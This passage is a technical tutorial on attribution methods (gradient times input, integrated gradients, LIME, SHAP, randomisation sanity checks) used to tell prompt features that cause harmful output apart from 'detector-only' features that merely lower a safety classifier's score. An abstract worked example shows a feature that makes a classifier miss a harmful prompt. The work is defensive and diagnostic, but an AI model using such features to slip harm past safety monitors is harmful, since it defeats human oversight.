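# Using attribution to separate input features that cause harm from features that only fool a safety classifier

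## The two questions behind one prompt, and how attribution scores its parts

Feature attribution methods score each part of a model's input by how much it contributed to the output. In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin give the example of a model that predicts flu from a patient's record. "Sneeze" and "headache" count towards the prediction, and "no fatigue" counts against it. When the input is text, the parts are words or tokens, the word fragments into which language models split text. Researchers built these methods for classifiers, which return a label or a number, and later applied them to large language models. *Interpretation Meets Safety* (2025), by Lee, Cho and colleagues, surveys nearly 70 works and devotes a section to finding the input tokens that contribute to unsafe behaviour.

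In a deployed system, two models often read the same prompt. The generator is the language model that answers it, and the safety classifier, or detector, labels the prompt or the answer as harmful or safe. Some safety classifiers are language models that run beside the generator (guard models), and others are small classifiers trained on the generator's internal activations (probes). Attribution can explain either the generator's output or the classifier's label, and the two explanations may differ. This is because some words in a prompt help cause a harmful answer, while others only mislead the classifier. People who maintain classifiers would like attribution to distinguish these two kinds of words.

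### Three functions of the same prompt

The generator turns a prompt, x, into a response, g(x). The safety classifier gives x a score, d(x), and flags the prompt when the score reaches a threshold. The harm of the response is h(x). Most generators sample words partly at random, so h(x) is, strictly speaking, the average harm of the responses the generator might give. Classifiers that also read the response fit the same scheme, because the response depends on x.

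Every attribution has a target, the quantity that the method divides among the parts of the input. A developer who uses h as the target is asking which parts of the prompt made the output harmful, and one who uses d is asking which parts moved the classifier. Developers want d to track h. If the two were the same function, any method that depends only on the function, and not on how a network computes it, would return the same scores for both. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) calls this requirement implementation invariance. So if such a method, with the same settings, gives different scores for h and d, the classifier is measuring something other than harm. Matching scores on one prompt don't prove that the classifier measures harm, because two functions can agree around that prompt and differ on another.

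### The roles a feature can play

A content feature determines what harmful thing the prompt asks for. A compliance feature makes the generator answer instead of refusing. A detector-only feature changes the safety classifier's verdict without changing how harmful the output is.

These are roles, and one piece of text can fill several. A passage that makes a request more specific may also make the generator more likely to answer, which makes it both a content feature and a compliance feature. If the passage also lowers the classifier's score, it still does not count as detector-only, because removing it would change the output. A sentence can contain one word that sets the subject and another that affects only the classifier, and a method that scores whole sentences will give a single number for both. Roles also depend on the models. Text that has no effect on one generator may make another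 comply, so the same words can be detector-only in one system and a compliance feature in another.

Detector-only features can arise without an adversary when a safety classifier learns shortcuts. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the label means. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It was right on 94% of held-out test posts, but LIME, the attribution method they were introducing, gave high scores to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have no connection to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Adding the word to a post would push the prediction towards atheism without changing the post's subject.

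### How the methods compute their scores

All the methods compare the actual input, explicitly or implicitly, with a baseline in which a feature is absent. One can create a baseline for text by deleting a word, replacing it with a neutral token, or setting its embedding (the list of numbers the model uses to represent the word) to zero.

Gradient times input is the cheapest method. It multiplies each input value by the slope of the target f with respect to that value:

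xᵢ × ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, describe gradient times input as a first-order estimate of how much the output changes when the input is set to zero, so zero is the baseline. For text, the product is computed for each number in a word's embedding, and the products are added up. The estimate is good where the function is close to a straight line and poor where it flattens out. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use the example of f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1. The function rises from 0 to about 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1, but its slope at x = 1 is only about 0.034. Gradient times input therefore gives x a score of about 0.034, which makes it look nearly irrelevant even though it accounts for the whole rise. A classifier's output can be similarly flat when its confidence is very high.

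Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, repair this by measuring the slope all the way from a baseline x′ to the input:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In practice, one averages the gradient at 20 to 300 points along the straight line between x and x′. The scores then add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In the example above, the single feature gets the full 0.993. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a zero embedding as the baseline. They also recommend checking that the model's output there is close to zero, so that one can read the scores as dividing up the whole output.

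Leave-one-out, also known as occlusion or erasure, takes a feature away and records the change:

f(x) − f(x without i)

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied leave-one-out to classifiers of film reviews, with the log-likelihood of the correct label as the target. Some words scored negative, meaning the model did better without them. The word at the top of that list was "revelatory", which in a negative review praised one performance in a film that the reviewer otherwise found flat. It pulled the model away from the correct label, much as a detector-only feature can hide harm from a safety classifier. Leave-one-out needs one extra run per word and no access to the model's internals, but it can miss redundant words. If either of two words is enough to trigger the output, removing one leaves the other in place, so both score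 zero.

Shapley values deal with redundancy by trying every combination. They come from game theory, where Shapley introduced them in 1953 as a way to share out a joint payoff among players. Let n be the number of features, and let v(S) be the value of the target when only the features in the set S are present. The score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The factor with the factorials is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. A Shapley value is therefore the average contribution of a feature when the features arrive one at a time in random order. Two redundant words get half the credit each.

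SHAP is the version of Shapley values that Lundberg and Lee (2017) devised for machine learning in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Most models cannot run with some of their inputs missing, so Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's expected output given the features in S. This makes the baseline the average prediction over the data. They proved that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions together: the scores and the baseline add up to the output, an absent feature scores zero, and a feature's score does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs. An exact answer takes 2ⁿ evaluations, which Sarpong and Commey call generally infeasible beyond 20 features. Kernel SHAP approximates the scores by sampling some of the subsets and fitting a weighted regression.

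LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, also works by regression. It removes random subsets of the prompt's words and runs the model on each altered text. It weights each result by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance of the altered text from the original and σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance. It then fits a linear model that predicts the output from which words are present, and uses each word's coefficient as its score. Ribeiro and colleagues allow only a fixed number K of non-zero coefficients, to keep the explanation short enough to read. According to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), the default software replaces every occurrence of a removed word with an "unknown" token and fits a ridge regression, which shrinks all the coefficients towards zero.

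Lee and colleagues note that methods that alter the input can produce unnatural text, unlike anything in the training data, and that the explanations may be worse as a result. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, to fill in masked positions. Because masked positions occur throughout its training, they can serve as a baseline that represents missing information. Ordinary generators are not trained this way, so the user has to choose a baseline, and that choice can change the result. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that a disagreement between two attributions is informative about the model only to the extent that both make the same assumptions. Comparisons between scores for h and scores for d should therefore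 use the same method and baseline.

### Faithfulness

An attribution method can follow its formula correctly and still misdescribe the model. Faithfulness is the degree to which an attribution matches what the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to a person. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would trust the nicer-looking explanations, even though the highlights would not reflect how the model reached its output.

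This confusion is easy to make in safety work. People expect the word that names a dangerous subject to matter, so a heat map that highlights that word looks right whether or not the model relied on it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should use neither human judgement nor human-provided labels. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation simpler than the model must lose information, so a determined critic can nearly always find an input on which it fails. It is more useful to ask whether the explanation is faithful enough for a given model and range of inputs.

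The usual tests remove features and watch the model. In a deletion test, one takes out the features in order of their scores, highest first, and a good ranking makes the output fall quickly. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, propose two related measures for a rationale r, the set of words that an explanation picks out. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's probability m for its predicted class when r goes:

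comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

If removing the chosen words, r, causes a large drop in the predicted probability, those words mattered. Sufficiency is measured the opposite way, by keeping only r and checking how far the probability drops. If it hardly drops, the chosen words were enough by themselves.

DeYoung and colleagues offer these tests as a starting point and say that how to measure faithfulness is an open question. Jacovi and Goldberg identify, but do not endorse, the linearity assumption behind such tests, which is that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another. Randomisation tests reveal other flaws in the scores.

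### A worked example

Suppose that a prompt has three features, a, b and c, each either present (1) or absent (0). The harm of the output and the classifier's score are

h = a·b

d = 0.9a + 0.1b − 0.6c

and the classifier flags at 0.5. One can think of a as a content feature, the dangerous subject, and of b as a compliance feature, whatever gets the generator to answer. Harm needs both. When all three features are present, h = 1 and d = 0.9 + 0.1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The output is harmful, and the classifier misses it.

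With zero as the baseline throughout, the scores for a, b and c come out as follows.

| Method | Target: harm h | Target: classifier score d |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1, 1, 0 | 0.9, 0.1, −0.6 |
| Leave-one-out | 1, 1, 0 | 0.9, 0.1, −0.6 |
| Integrated gradients | ½, ½, 0 | 0.9, 0.1, −0.6 |
| Shapley values | ½, ½, 0 | 0.9, 0.1, −0.6 |

The methods give the same scores for d because d is a weighted sum, so each feature contributes its weight regardless of the other features. LIME also gives these scores if it has no penalty or word limit. With a limit of two words, it would have to drop one of the three features, most likely b.

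The methods disagree on h. Removing either a or b eliminates the harm, so leave-one-out gives each a score of 1, and the scores add up to 2 even though the total harm is only 1. The linearity assumption fails here because the contribution of a depends entirely on b. Shapley values share the credit. In half of all orderings, a arrives after b and completes the pair, and in the other half it adds nothing, so its average contribution is ½. Integrated gradients also give a a score of ½, because on the straight line from (0,0,0) to (1,1,1), the slope of h with respect to a equals the current value of b, which rises evenly from 0 to 1. This agreement is partly luck. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, with a zero baseline, where integrated gradients assign all the credit to x₁ but Shapley values still split it evenly.

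Changing the baseline changes the question, so two baselines can give different answers without either being wrong. Sarpong and Commey show that when a function is the product of two features and the baseline already contains the first, integrated gradients assign all the credit to the second. Here, if the baseline is a prompt that already names the dangerous subject, the question is what else the harm required, and the answer is b alone.

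Despite these differences, every row of the table shows that c is a detector-only feature, with scores of 0 on harm and −0.6 on the classifier. Removing c confirms this, because the harm stays at 1 while the classifier's score rises to 1.0, well past the threshold. The comparison also shows that b matters as much as a to the harm but hardly at all to the classifier. A developer who looked only at the scores for d would see that c lowered the classifier's score, but not whether c had also made the output safer, in which case the lower score would have been correct.

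The scores for h do not separate content from compliance, because a and b play identical roles in the product. Separating them requires another target, such as whether the generator answers at all. Suppose the generator refuses only when a is present and b is absent. Leave-one-out at (1,1,1) then gives 0, 1, 0 for this target, so only b has a nonzero score.

The attributions also depend on whether the target is the classifier's score or its yes-or-no verdict. Of the eight possible prompts, this classifier flags exactly those that contain a but not c. With the verdict as the target, leave-one-out gives a, b and c scores of 0, 0 and −1, because only removing c changes the verdict. Their Shapley values are ½, 0 and −½. Gradient methods are of little use here because the verdict is flat everywhere except at the threshold. For a similar reason, Shrikumar and colleagues recommend attributing the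 number a network computes before its final squashing function. If the output after that function is attributed instead, two strong features that point the same way each receive only half of what one of them would receive alone.

The faithfulness measures also apply to h. The rationale {a} has a perfect comprehensiveness of 1 because the harm vanishes without a, but it fails on sufficiency because a alone produces no harm. Comprehensiveness alone therefore doesn't show that b is missing. The rationale {a, b} passes both tests.

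LIME can give a nonzero score to an unused feature even in this small example. Suppose it keeps one, two or three of the features with equal probability and weights every sample equally. Least squares on h then gives 2/3 for a, 2/3 for b and 1/6 for c, although h ignores c. The 1/6 comes from fitting a linear model to a product on an uneven sample, and someone who trusted it would wrongly conclude that c contributed to the harm. Sarpong and Commey accordingly list LIME as only conditionally meeting the rule that an unused feature scores zero.

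### What the example took for granted

Two things made this easy. Both functions were known, and one could switch each feature on and off without disturbing the others.

In real prompts, words depend on their neighbours, so taking one out can change what the rest mean. Features also occur together in the data, which matters for any method that fills in absent features with likely values. Suppose that a and b are each present in half of all prompts, independently of each other, and that c appears exactly when a does. The conditional form of SHAP, where v(S) is the expected harm given the features in S, then scores a at 1/6, b at 5/12 and c at 1/6. The harm function still does not depend on c, but c gets credit because its presence predicts harm as well as a's does. The alternative is to set absent features regardless of the others. This returns c's score to zero, but it means running the model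 on combinations that never occur. Sarpong and Commey note that in general the two forms agree only when the features are independent, and that researchers dispute which one to prefer.

A developer who owns the safety classifier can compute d on any prompt. Nobody has a formula for h, because the harm of the generator's text depends on what that text would let someone do. Attribution requires a number, so in practice developers use a proxy for h, and three are common.

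One is the logit of the first token. A logit is the raw score a language model gives each candidate for the next token before converting the scores into probabilities. The first token of a response often shows whether a refusal or an answer has begun, and a single backward pass is enough to attribute its logit to the words of the prompt. But this logit mostly captures compliance, and a generator can start to comply and then write something useless or harmless.

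Another is the probability of a fixed response. One takes a harmful answer that the generator has given, holds it constant, and asks how likely each word of the prompt made it. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, define such a score for a response r, a prompt p and the token at position μ:

A(μ) = log [ P(r given p) / P(r given p with token μ unknown) ]

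This is leave-one-out with a more careful baseline. The calculation keeps the token's position in the prompt and averages over every token in the vocabulary that could fill it, weighting each by how well it fits the surrounding words. Shilpika and colleagues tried the score on eight models and seven prompts. Its drawback as a stand-in for harm is that it measures the probability of one fixed response. If changing a word would lead the generator to express the same harmful content differently, the probability of the original wording falls and the word gets a high score, even though the harm is unchanged. A detector-only feature that also affects the style of the answer would therefore look like a cause of harm.

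The remaining proxy is a judge, a model or rubric that scores how harmful a response is. The generator answers each altered prompt and the judge scores the new answer, so a change in wording need not count as a change in harm. This proxy comes closest to h, but it is slow. Gradients do not pass easily through sampled text, which leaves leave-one-out, sampled Shapley values and LIME. All three require generating many responses and averaging out chance variation. Judges also make errors, and if a judge makes the same mistake about c as the classifier does, c gets the same score on both lists and no longer stands out.

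## Randomisation tests of attribution methods and of the scores that grade them

An attribution that describes a model should change when someone destroys what the model has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) presents two tests based on this idea. A saliency map is a set of attribution scores for the pixels of an image, drawn as a heat map. The tests compare the maps that a trained network and a ruined copy of it produce for the same image. If the two maps agree, the attribution method is insensitive to what the network learned, and a developer can't use it to find faults in the network.

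### Destroying the weights, then the labels

The first test replaces trained weights with random ones. The cascading version randomises the layers one by one, starting from the output layer and computing a new map after each, until no trained weights are left. The independent version randomises a single layer and leaves the rest unchanged, to find out which layers the map depends on.

In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. Such a network has memorised its training set and does no better than chance on new images. They give the example of a network trained to diagnose patients from CT scans. If an explanation stays the same after the network is retrained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it does not explain the relation between scan and diagnosis.

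They ran the weight test on Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs from the ImageNet collection, and on smaller networks for handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). The label test covered only the smaller networks. Besides gradient times input and integrated gradients, they examined several methods designed for images:

- the plain gradient, without multiplication by the input;
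- SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of noisy copies of the image;
- guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network;
- GradCAM, which works from the last convolutional layer and marks coarse regions;
- Guided GradCAM, the product of the previous two.

Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps using four measures of similarity. The first two are Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the scores, computed once with the signs and once on absolute values. The third is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares patterns patch by patch. The fourth is the correlation between histograms of the directions in which each map changes. Unrelated random maps score close to zero on all four.

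The gradient and GradCAM passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed, since their maps hardly changed however much of the network was randomised. For a network that estimated children's ages from bone X-rays, guided backpropagation gave virtually indistinguishable maps whether the weights were trained or random.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. For a photograph of a bird, the outline remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, and the rank correlation of absolute values stayed high. When the signs were kept, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. In the label test, the digit likewise remained visible, but many of the signs changed.

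### The edge detector

Adebayo and colleagues compared the saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model or training data. This output closely resembled some of the maps, especially those from guided backpropagation. They offer two reasons for the resemblance. A convolutional layer with random weights already responds differently at an edge than on a uniform patch, so the architecture alone can produce outlines. And any method that multiplies by the input copies the input's shape into the map, even when the other factor is noise. A person who sees the outline of a bird may then take it as evidence that the network relied on the bird.

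A text counterpart would be a method that highlights every word on a fixed list of alarming words, regardless of which generator or safety classifier it is meant to explain. Randomising the model would reveal this flaw, because the highlights would not change.

### How much of the failure came from the signs

The mixed result for integrated gradients had already caused a dispute. In an earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues had reported that random and trained networks produce visually and numerically similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly, two of the three inventors of integrated gradients, replied in *A Note about* (2018) that nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. With a black baseline, those pixels score exactly zero for any network. These shared zeros inflate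 the rank correlation between absolute values. If two vectors have unrelated positive entries, setting the same half of the entries to zero in both raises their rank correlation above 0.8.

When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation between the trained and random networks' attributions fell to about 0.4. The remaining correlation came from multiplying by the input, since two random vectors multiplied by the same image correlate at about 0.42. With the signs restored, the correlation dropped to zero. They concluded only that this experiment hadn't shown integrated gradients to be untrustworthy. The later paper by Adebayo and colleagues reports the correlation both with and without signs, and the disagreement there is mostly about whether people read the signs or the outlines.

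The sign of an attribution matters more for a safety classifier than for a classifier that recognises birds. If a feature hides harm from the safety classifier without changing the harm itself, a map of absolute values would make it look like a word that raises the harm score.

Outlines seem to be less of a problem for text. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) repeated the tests on BERT, a language model they had fine-tuned to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. After they randomised its layers, the median similarity between the old and new integrated gradients was close to zero. They explain the difference from images by the summing over each word's embedding. Positive and negative terms cancel in the sum, and embeddings have no visible shape that could survive. This is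 encouraging, but it rests on one model and a handful of sentences.

### Failures that come from the task or from the test

A map can also stay the same because the right answer stays the same. An MNIST image contains a digit and nothing else, so a good map of a trained network highlights the digit, and so may the map of a random one. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, describe this as confounding. The task determines both what the trained network learns and which images the tester uses. They therefore average the effect of randomisation over tasks t:

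Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] × Pr(T = t | X = x)

Here S is the saliency map, Mₜ the network trained on task t, and M′ the random network. If Λ(x) is zero, the method is insensitive to the model.

Yona and Greenfeld then built tasks in which a trained network should rely on different parts of the image than a random one. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digit images and trained one network to classify the added shape and another to classify the digit. Both reached 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second, and neither map resembled that of a random network. In another task, each image joined two photographs, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this test too, as did the plain gradient. The original failure was therefore partly due to the images. The digit experiment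 also resembles the comparison between h and d, because it compares two models on the same input, and guided backpropagation produced a different map for each.

Guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output's score back through the network layer by layer, do badly on randomisation tests. But when Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) blurred the regions that each attribution method scored highest in 1,000 ImageNet images, these two methods predicted the drop in the network's output better than the gradient methods did. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, they attribute this contradiction to two flaws in the randomisation test.

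One problem with randomisation tests that compare attribution maps using SSIM is that they give noisy maps good scores. SSIM includes the covariance of two patches, and random noise has no covariance with anything, so a noisy map looks maximally changed. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which explains part of their good result.

The other flaw concerns the order of randomisation. When only the top layers are random, the network is

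f(x) = g(φ(x), θ)

where φ stands for the intact lower layers and θ for the random weights above them. If φ ignores a feature, every g built on it ignores that feature too, and a faithful method must give it a score of zero both before and after. Strong activations in φ also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues prove a bound for a single neuron with random weights. For equally many strong and weak activations that differ at least tenfold, their formula gives the weak ones a chance of about 3% of outweighing a positive contribution from the strong ones. Skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, preserve even more. In a ResNet-34, many outputs barely moved after one layer became random, and a faithful map should not have moved much either.

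Binder and colleagues accept that explanations must depend on the model's weights, but they object to ranking methods by how much their maps change and recommend the test only as a yes-or-no check. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two fixes. The first averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing, which removes some of the advantage of noisy methods. This shrank the largest gap between methods from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so noise explains only a small part of the gap. The second randomises the whole network and measures how much more disordered the map becomes, instead of comparing the two maps pixel by pixel.

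Whether an attribution method passes a randomisation test can still depend on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) studies an image model with built-in explanations. The built-in map would fail by cosine similarity, which stayed at 0.963 after full randomisation, but smooth maps without negative values score high on this measure almost regardless of content. The map would pass by two other measures, because the rank correlation of its patches turned negative and the overlap between the top tenths of the old and new maps was 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

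### What a pass proves

Passing a randomisation test proves that a method's scores depend on the model, but not that they rank the features correctly. If the sign of every score is reversed, the correlation between the maps from before and after randomisation stays the same, because both maps are reversed. The reversed method therefore also passes, even though it ranks the features in the opposite order. In the worked example, it would show c, the feature that hides harm from the classifier, as the strongest sign of harm.

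Developers can also modify a method until it passes. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) compares the gradients of all labels, rather than only the chosen one, and sets some pixels to zero. With this change, gradient times input and LRP pass. The change may well improve the maps, but passing the tests isn't enough to show that it does. Sarpong and Commey treat both of the original tests as necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass them and still be uninformative for the task.

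*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports a failed randomisation test of a new method, SplitLRP. Randomising the last three feed-forward layers of an image network left the rank correlation at about 1.00. The paper attributes this to the final layers having little effect on how SplitLRP distributes its scores. SplitLRP is therefore a poor choice for a developer who suspects a fault in those layers. But the test left the lower layers intact, so it does not show that the method is insensitive to the whole network.

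### The scores that grade attributions

Researchers mostly use deletion tests and similar tests to check whether a ranking is correct, but the scores these tests produce need checking too. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) examined such scores in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, using a network that classified the small photographs in CIFAR-10 with 86% accuracy. They graded four attribution methods and an edge detector on all 10,000 test images.

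Their main score was the area over the perturbation curve. For L removed pixels it is

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σₖ [f(x) − f(x after k removals)]

averaged over the images, with k running from 1 to L. If the pixels with the highest scores go first, a high value is good. If those with the lowest scores go first, a low value is good. A second score, which they call faithfulness, correlates each pixel's attribution with the drop in output when that pixel alone changes.

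Tomsett and colleagues treated each image as a rater that ranks the attribution methods, and measured the agreement between raters with Krippendorff's alpha. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, and researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48. Excluding the edge detector, whose rank varied less across images than those of the real methods, lowered it to 0.37. Replacing removed pixels with random colours, instead of the average colour of the data, lowered it from 0.48 to 0.22. A method that scores best on average may therefore do badly on the prompt or image that a developer is investigating.

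The ranking of the methods also depended on the order of removal. Gradient times input and SHAP did best when the pixels with the highest scores were removed first, but when the lowest went first, gradient times input came last and the edge detector was among the best. Tomsett and colleagues suspect that negative scores contributed. The network was more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, so its output could barely rise when pixels that counted against the class were removed. On the 1,600 images with a confidence of at most 80%, methods with negative scores did better than random. The same could happen with a safety classifier. If a prompt's harm score is already at its maximum, removing a detector-only feature cannot raise it, and a deletion test gives no credit to the attribution that found the feature.

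Tomsett and colleagues present this as an illustration from one network and one dataset, but newer work has found similar problems with a different kind of model. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) trained a transformer to sort breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They kept 116 of their 1,022 scans for testing. They compared seven attribution methods under four ways of removing a patch: painting it black, painting it white, filling it with the lowest intensity in the scan, or blocking the transformer's attention to it. The table gives the area under the confidence curve in the deletion test for some of the methods, where lower is better.

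| Method | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| GradCAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the best methods barely beat a random order, and HiResCAM does slightly worse than random. All three easily beat a random order when attention is blocked instead. Black is far outside the range of the scans, so painting any patch black makes the model less confident. GradCAM and gradient attention rollout also swap first place, but this means less because their confidence intervals overlap in every column.

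Poolpol and colleagues found a second confound: some methods compute a map for a chosen class, while attention maps are the same for every class. When the researchers averaged GradCAM's maps over the classes, its deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, behind the attention maps' 0.407 and 0.413. Part of GradCAM's lead therefore came from explaining a specific class. Comparing h with d requires maps that are specific to an output, because an attention map by itself cannot separate the features behind one output of a model from those behind another. The classifier was right on only 57% of the test scans, and the rankings might differ for a more accurate one.

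### Scores that rise because more of the text remains

In language models, researchers have tried to avoid the unnatural inputs that deletion creates by removing words at random, with probabilities that depend on their attribution scores. In soft sufficiency, a word with score s, between 0 and 1, stays with probability s, and the model sees zeros in place of the embeddings of the others. Let Δ be the distance between the model's predictions for the next token before and after this thinning, and Δ₀ the distance when every embedding is zero. Then

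soft sufficiency = max(0, Δ₀ − Δ) / Δ₀

Soft comprehensiveness reverses the masking, so that a word disappears with probability s. It equals Δ/Δ₀, and a high value is again good.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, noticed that the average score determines how many words remain. Suppose one method gives every word 0.8 and another gives every word 0.2, so neither distinguishes the words that matter. The first still keeps four times as many words in the sufficiency test, so the predictions usually stay closer to the original. In the comprehensiveness test it removes four times as many, so the predictions usually move further away. The first method therefore tends to do better on both tests just because its scores are larger.

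The effect is large in practice. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, random scores kept 80 words on average and reached a soft sufficiency of 0.132, while integrated gradients kept 18 words on average and reached 0.089. Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, had the highest soft sufficiency, 0.138, and kept 62 words.

Their correction raises all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a fixed fraction π:

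(1/m) × Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π

where m is the number of words. The order of the words stays the same, and every method now keeps the same expected share of the text. The two constant methods above become identical. Huang and Chan repeated the comparison for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95, on five datasets and two models. Random scores then had the lowest average sufficiency for both models, as they should.

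On comprehensiveness, random scores still beat at least two established methods on average for each model. Most methods beat random scores only when π exceeded about 0.5. Huang and Chan don't know whether the models need that much context to do the task or whether the methods put the top words in the wrong order. Either way, comparing attributions for h with attributions for d requires the correction, because otherwise one set may look more faithful only because its scores are larger.

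### A matching test for generator and classifier

The randomisation test can be extended to a system with two models. Suppose we replace the safety classifier's weights with random ones, leave the generator unchanged, and recompute the attributions for h and d on the same prompt. The harm of the generator's answer, h, does not depend on the classifier's weights, so only the scores for d should change. This prediction is derived from the definitions of h and d, not taken from a published experiment.

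In the worked example, the random classifier could be d′ = −0.2a + 0.5b + 0.3c. The Shapley values of a, b and c on the classifier's score would then change from 0.9, 0.1 and −0.6 to −0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, while those on harm would stay at ½, ½ and 0. A list of alarming words would fail the test because it gives the same scores for d and d′.

The critics' objections suggest randomising all layers, keeping the signs of the scores, and adding up each word's scores over its embedding. Several random classifiers are better than one, because the similarity among their attributions shows how much agreement comes from the input and the architecture alone. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which applied integrated gradients to a weather model, compared five random copies with one another and with the trained model. The trained model's attributions always resembled those of the random copies less than the copies' attributions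 resembled one another. The same result for a safety classifier would show that its attributions depend on its training.

The generator-side scores should match exactly if the target is the probability of a fixed response. If a judge scores newly sampled answers, the generator-side scores will vary by chance, and one has to repeat the calculation with the original classifier to measure how much they normally vary.

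A larger change in the scores for h would mean that the measurement of harm depends on the classifier. This happens easily when a developer measures only the text that reaches the user. In the worked example, the classifier would block the prompt without c, and the user would receive nothing harmful. Leave-one-out on delivered harm therefore gives 1, 1, 1, and c looks like a cause of harm. With d′, the prompt scores 0.6, above the threshold of 0.5, and is blocked, so the attributions become 0, 0, −1. This change shows that the developer measured the harm of the filtered system rather than that of the generator. The test also detects a judge that shares its weights with the classifier, but not a separate judge that has learned the same mistake from similar data.

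The reverse test, which randomises the generator and leaves the classifier intact, is less useful when a judge supplies h. A random generator produces gibberish, so h is zero for every prompt and every feature scores zero.

Probes complicate both versions of the test. A probe reads the generator's activations, so it has the form g(φ(x)) that Binder and colleagues analysed, where φ is the generator's layers. Randomising the probe leaves φ intact, so the old and new scores should still be somewhat similar. Randomising the generator changes both its answer and the probe's input. The matching test is easiest to interpret for a guard model that reads only the prompt and has its own weights.

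## Planted shortcuts, where the right answer is known

Testing whether an attribution method ranks features correctly requires a model whose important features are known in advance. Researchers create one by planting a shortcut. They insert an artificial cue into the training data so that it predicts the label, verify that the trained model relies on it, and check whether the attribution method ranks it first. Sarpong and Commey note that human rationales alone cannot supply this ground truth. A planted cue also resembles a detector-only feature, because it changes a classifier's verdict but is unrelated to the label's meaning.

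### Special tokens in text classifiers

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) presents a protocol of this kind for text. It begins with a BERT model that classifies the sentiment of a sentence from a film review. The word "eastwood" received the highest score in the sentence from gradient size, the lowest from gradient times input and LIME, and one in the middle from integrated gradients. A developer who suspected that the model had linked certain names to good or bad reviews would not know which method to trust.

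Bastings and colleagues planted three kinds of shortcut, using tokens that did not occur in the original data:

- a single token, whose presence determines the label;
- a token in context, which determines the label only if a second special token is also present;
- an ordered pair, where the label depends on which of two tokens comes first.

The two-token shortcuts imitate patterns in real data. For example, sentiment classifiers learn to rely on ratings such as "3 out of 10", in which "3" alone doesn't show whether the reviewer liked the film.

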